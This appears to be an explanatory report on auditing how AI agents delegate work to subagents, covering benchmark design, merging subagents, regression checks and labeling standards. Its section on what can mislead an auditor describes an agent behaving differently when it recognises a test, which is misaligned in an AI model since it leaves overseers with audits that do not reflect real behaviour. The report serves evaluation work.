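Every main agent in the study could run Python, even when it worked alone, but none of the measures tracks whether it did. An agent that opened 50 records one at a time and an agent that processed them with a ten-line program both count as not delegating. When a model delegated needlessly, the researchers therefore can't tell whether the better alternative was a script or just a few tool calls.

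Some of the ideal plans also delegate work that a script does. One task is to survey five research papers and produce a workbook and a presentation. In the plan, the main agent starts two subagents to explore the sources and five to read one paper each. It then assembles all the findings and statistics, starts two more subagents to write the files, and tells each to use a single Python program. The main agent could have run those programs itself with the data it already had, but it would then match the plan less closely.

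The task's wording also favors subagents, telling the model that "this is a multi-agent task" and that a single subagent must write each file. To test whether a model prefers simple means, an auditor could keep the 166 tasks, remove such hints, and add a script to every plan where one would be adequate. The auditor could then use the existing results to count how many of the 89 tasks still needed a subagent.

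### Auditing a whole system

Sometimes developers have already decided which subagent handles what, so the agent makes no choice that can be audited. Anthropic's migration kit, released with its October advice on merging subagents, helps developers review this kind of decision by identifying the patterns in their system, evaluating alternatives and verifying which works best. They can practise on a mock system first.

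Companies may not notice a bad architecture if each team tests only its own part. The billing team's subagent may score well on billing questions and the shipping team's subagent on delivery questions, while customers wait for the two to exchange messages. Anthropic found that in large organisations nobody is responsible for the full set of tests, and managers rely on these narrow scores. One company that compared whole systems found a single agent loop ran about twice as fast as its team of agents.

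*Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on Anthropic's advice against letting subagents proliferate, describes the recommended procedure. Developers begin with about ten sample tasks with known good results. They look for subagents that wait for one another, use the same data or often run together. They then let the main agent call these subagents as tools, which provides a baseline without any rewriting. After that, they merge one subagent at a time, turning its instructions into a skill and its connections to other software into tools.

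After each merger, developers check which tasks changed from pass to fail. The overall score can hide a new failure if another task starts passing. In one example, merging made a customer support agent faster but broke a workflow, because the main agent answered a question about a delivery date itself instead of checking with the shipping specialist.

Repeating each task matters as much as choosing it well. One regression appeared in only one of two runs. A fault that occurs half the time has a 50% chance of not appearing in a single run, but only about a 3% chance of not appearing in five. Ten tasks is also a small sample. A merged agent that passes all ten could plausibly still fail a quarter of similar tasks.

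The procedure compares one agent with several, so developers who want the least agentic option should also consider a script or a fixed tool. For example, a tool that looks up the delivery date in the shipping system would do the specialist's job without a second agent, provided that the main agent always calls it. Cornelißen also notes that the article promotes Anthropic's own migration aids, whose value nobody has independently confirmed.

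### What can mislead an auditor

Every needless delegation rate depends on someone's judgement of what is adequate. In the example with 30 needless delegations, suppose a second reviewer decides that the scripts for 10 of those tasks were not good enough. The rate falls from 15% (30 of 200) to 10.5% (20 of 190), a change as large as many of the improvements an auditor might be looking for. The standard should therefore be set before anyone setting it sees the agent's choices, and by people who didn't train the agent. Two of them should label the tasks separately, and the auditor should report how often they disagreed.

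Repeated runs can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an auditor runs 20 tasks ten times each, and the agent makes the same choice every time it sees a task. The interval around 15% is then roughly 5% to 36%, not the 11% to 21% that 200 different tasks would give. More runs help measure how consistent the agent is, but the auditor needs more tasks to learn how it handles other work.

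An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Audit tasks tend to be tidier than real ones, with short instructions, complete folders and an obvious right answer. An agent that has learned to write scripts for such tasks may go back to delegating when an accountant sends it half-finished folders. Auditors can reduce this problem by copying tasks from real work, including the untidy parts. They should then compare the agent's choices in the test with its traces from similar jobs. If it delegates 15% of regular folders in the audit and 40% in ordinary use, the audit didn't capture its ordinary behaviour, even if the only cause is that real conversations are longer.

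Counting subagents also misses the model calls that scripts make, so auditors need the same kind of central log of model calls that the training scheme uses. They should report scripts' calls separately from subagents, because a model has far less discretion when it answers 300 narrow questions about free-text invoices than when it runs as 300 agents with their own tools.
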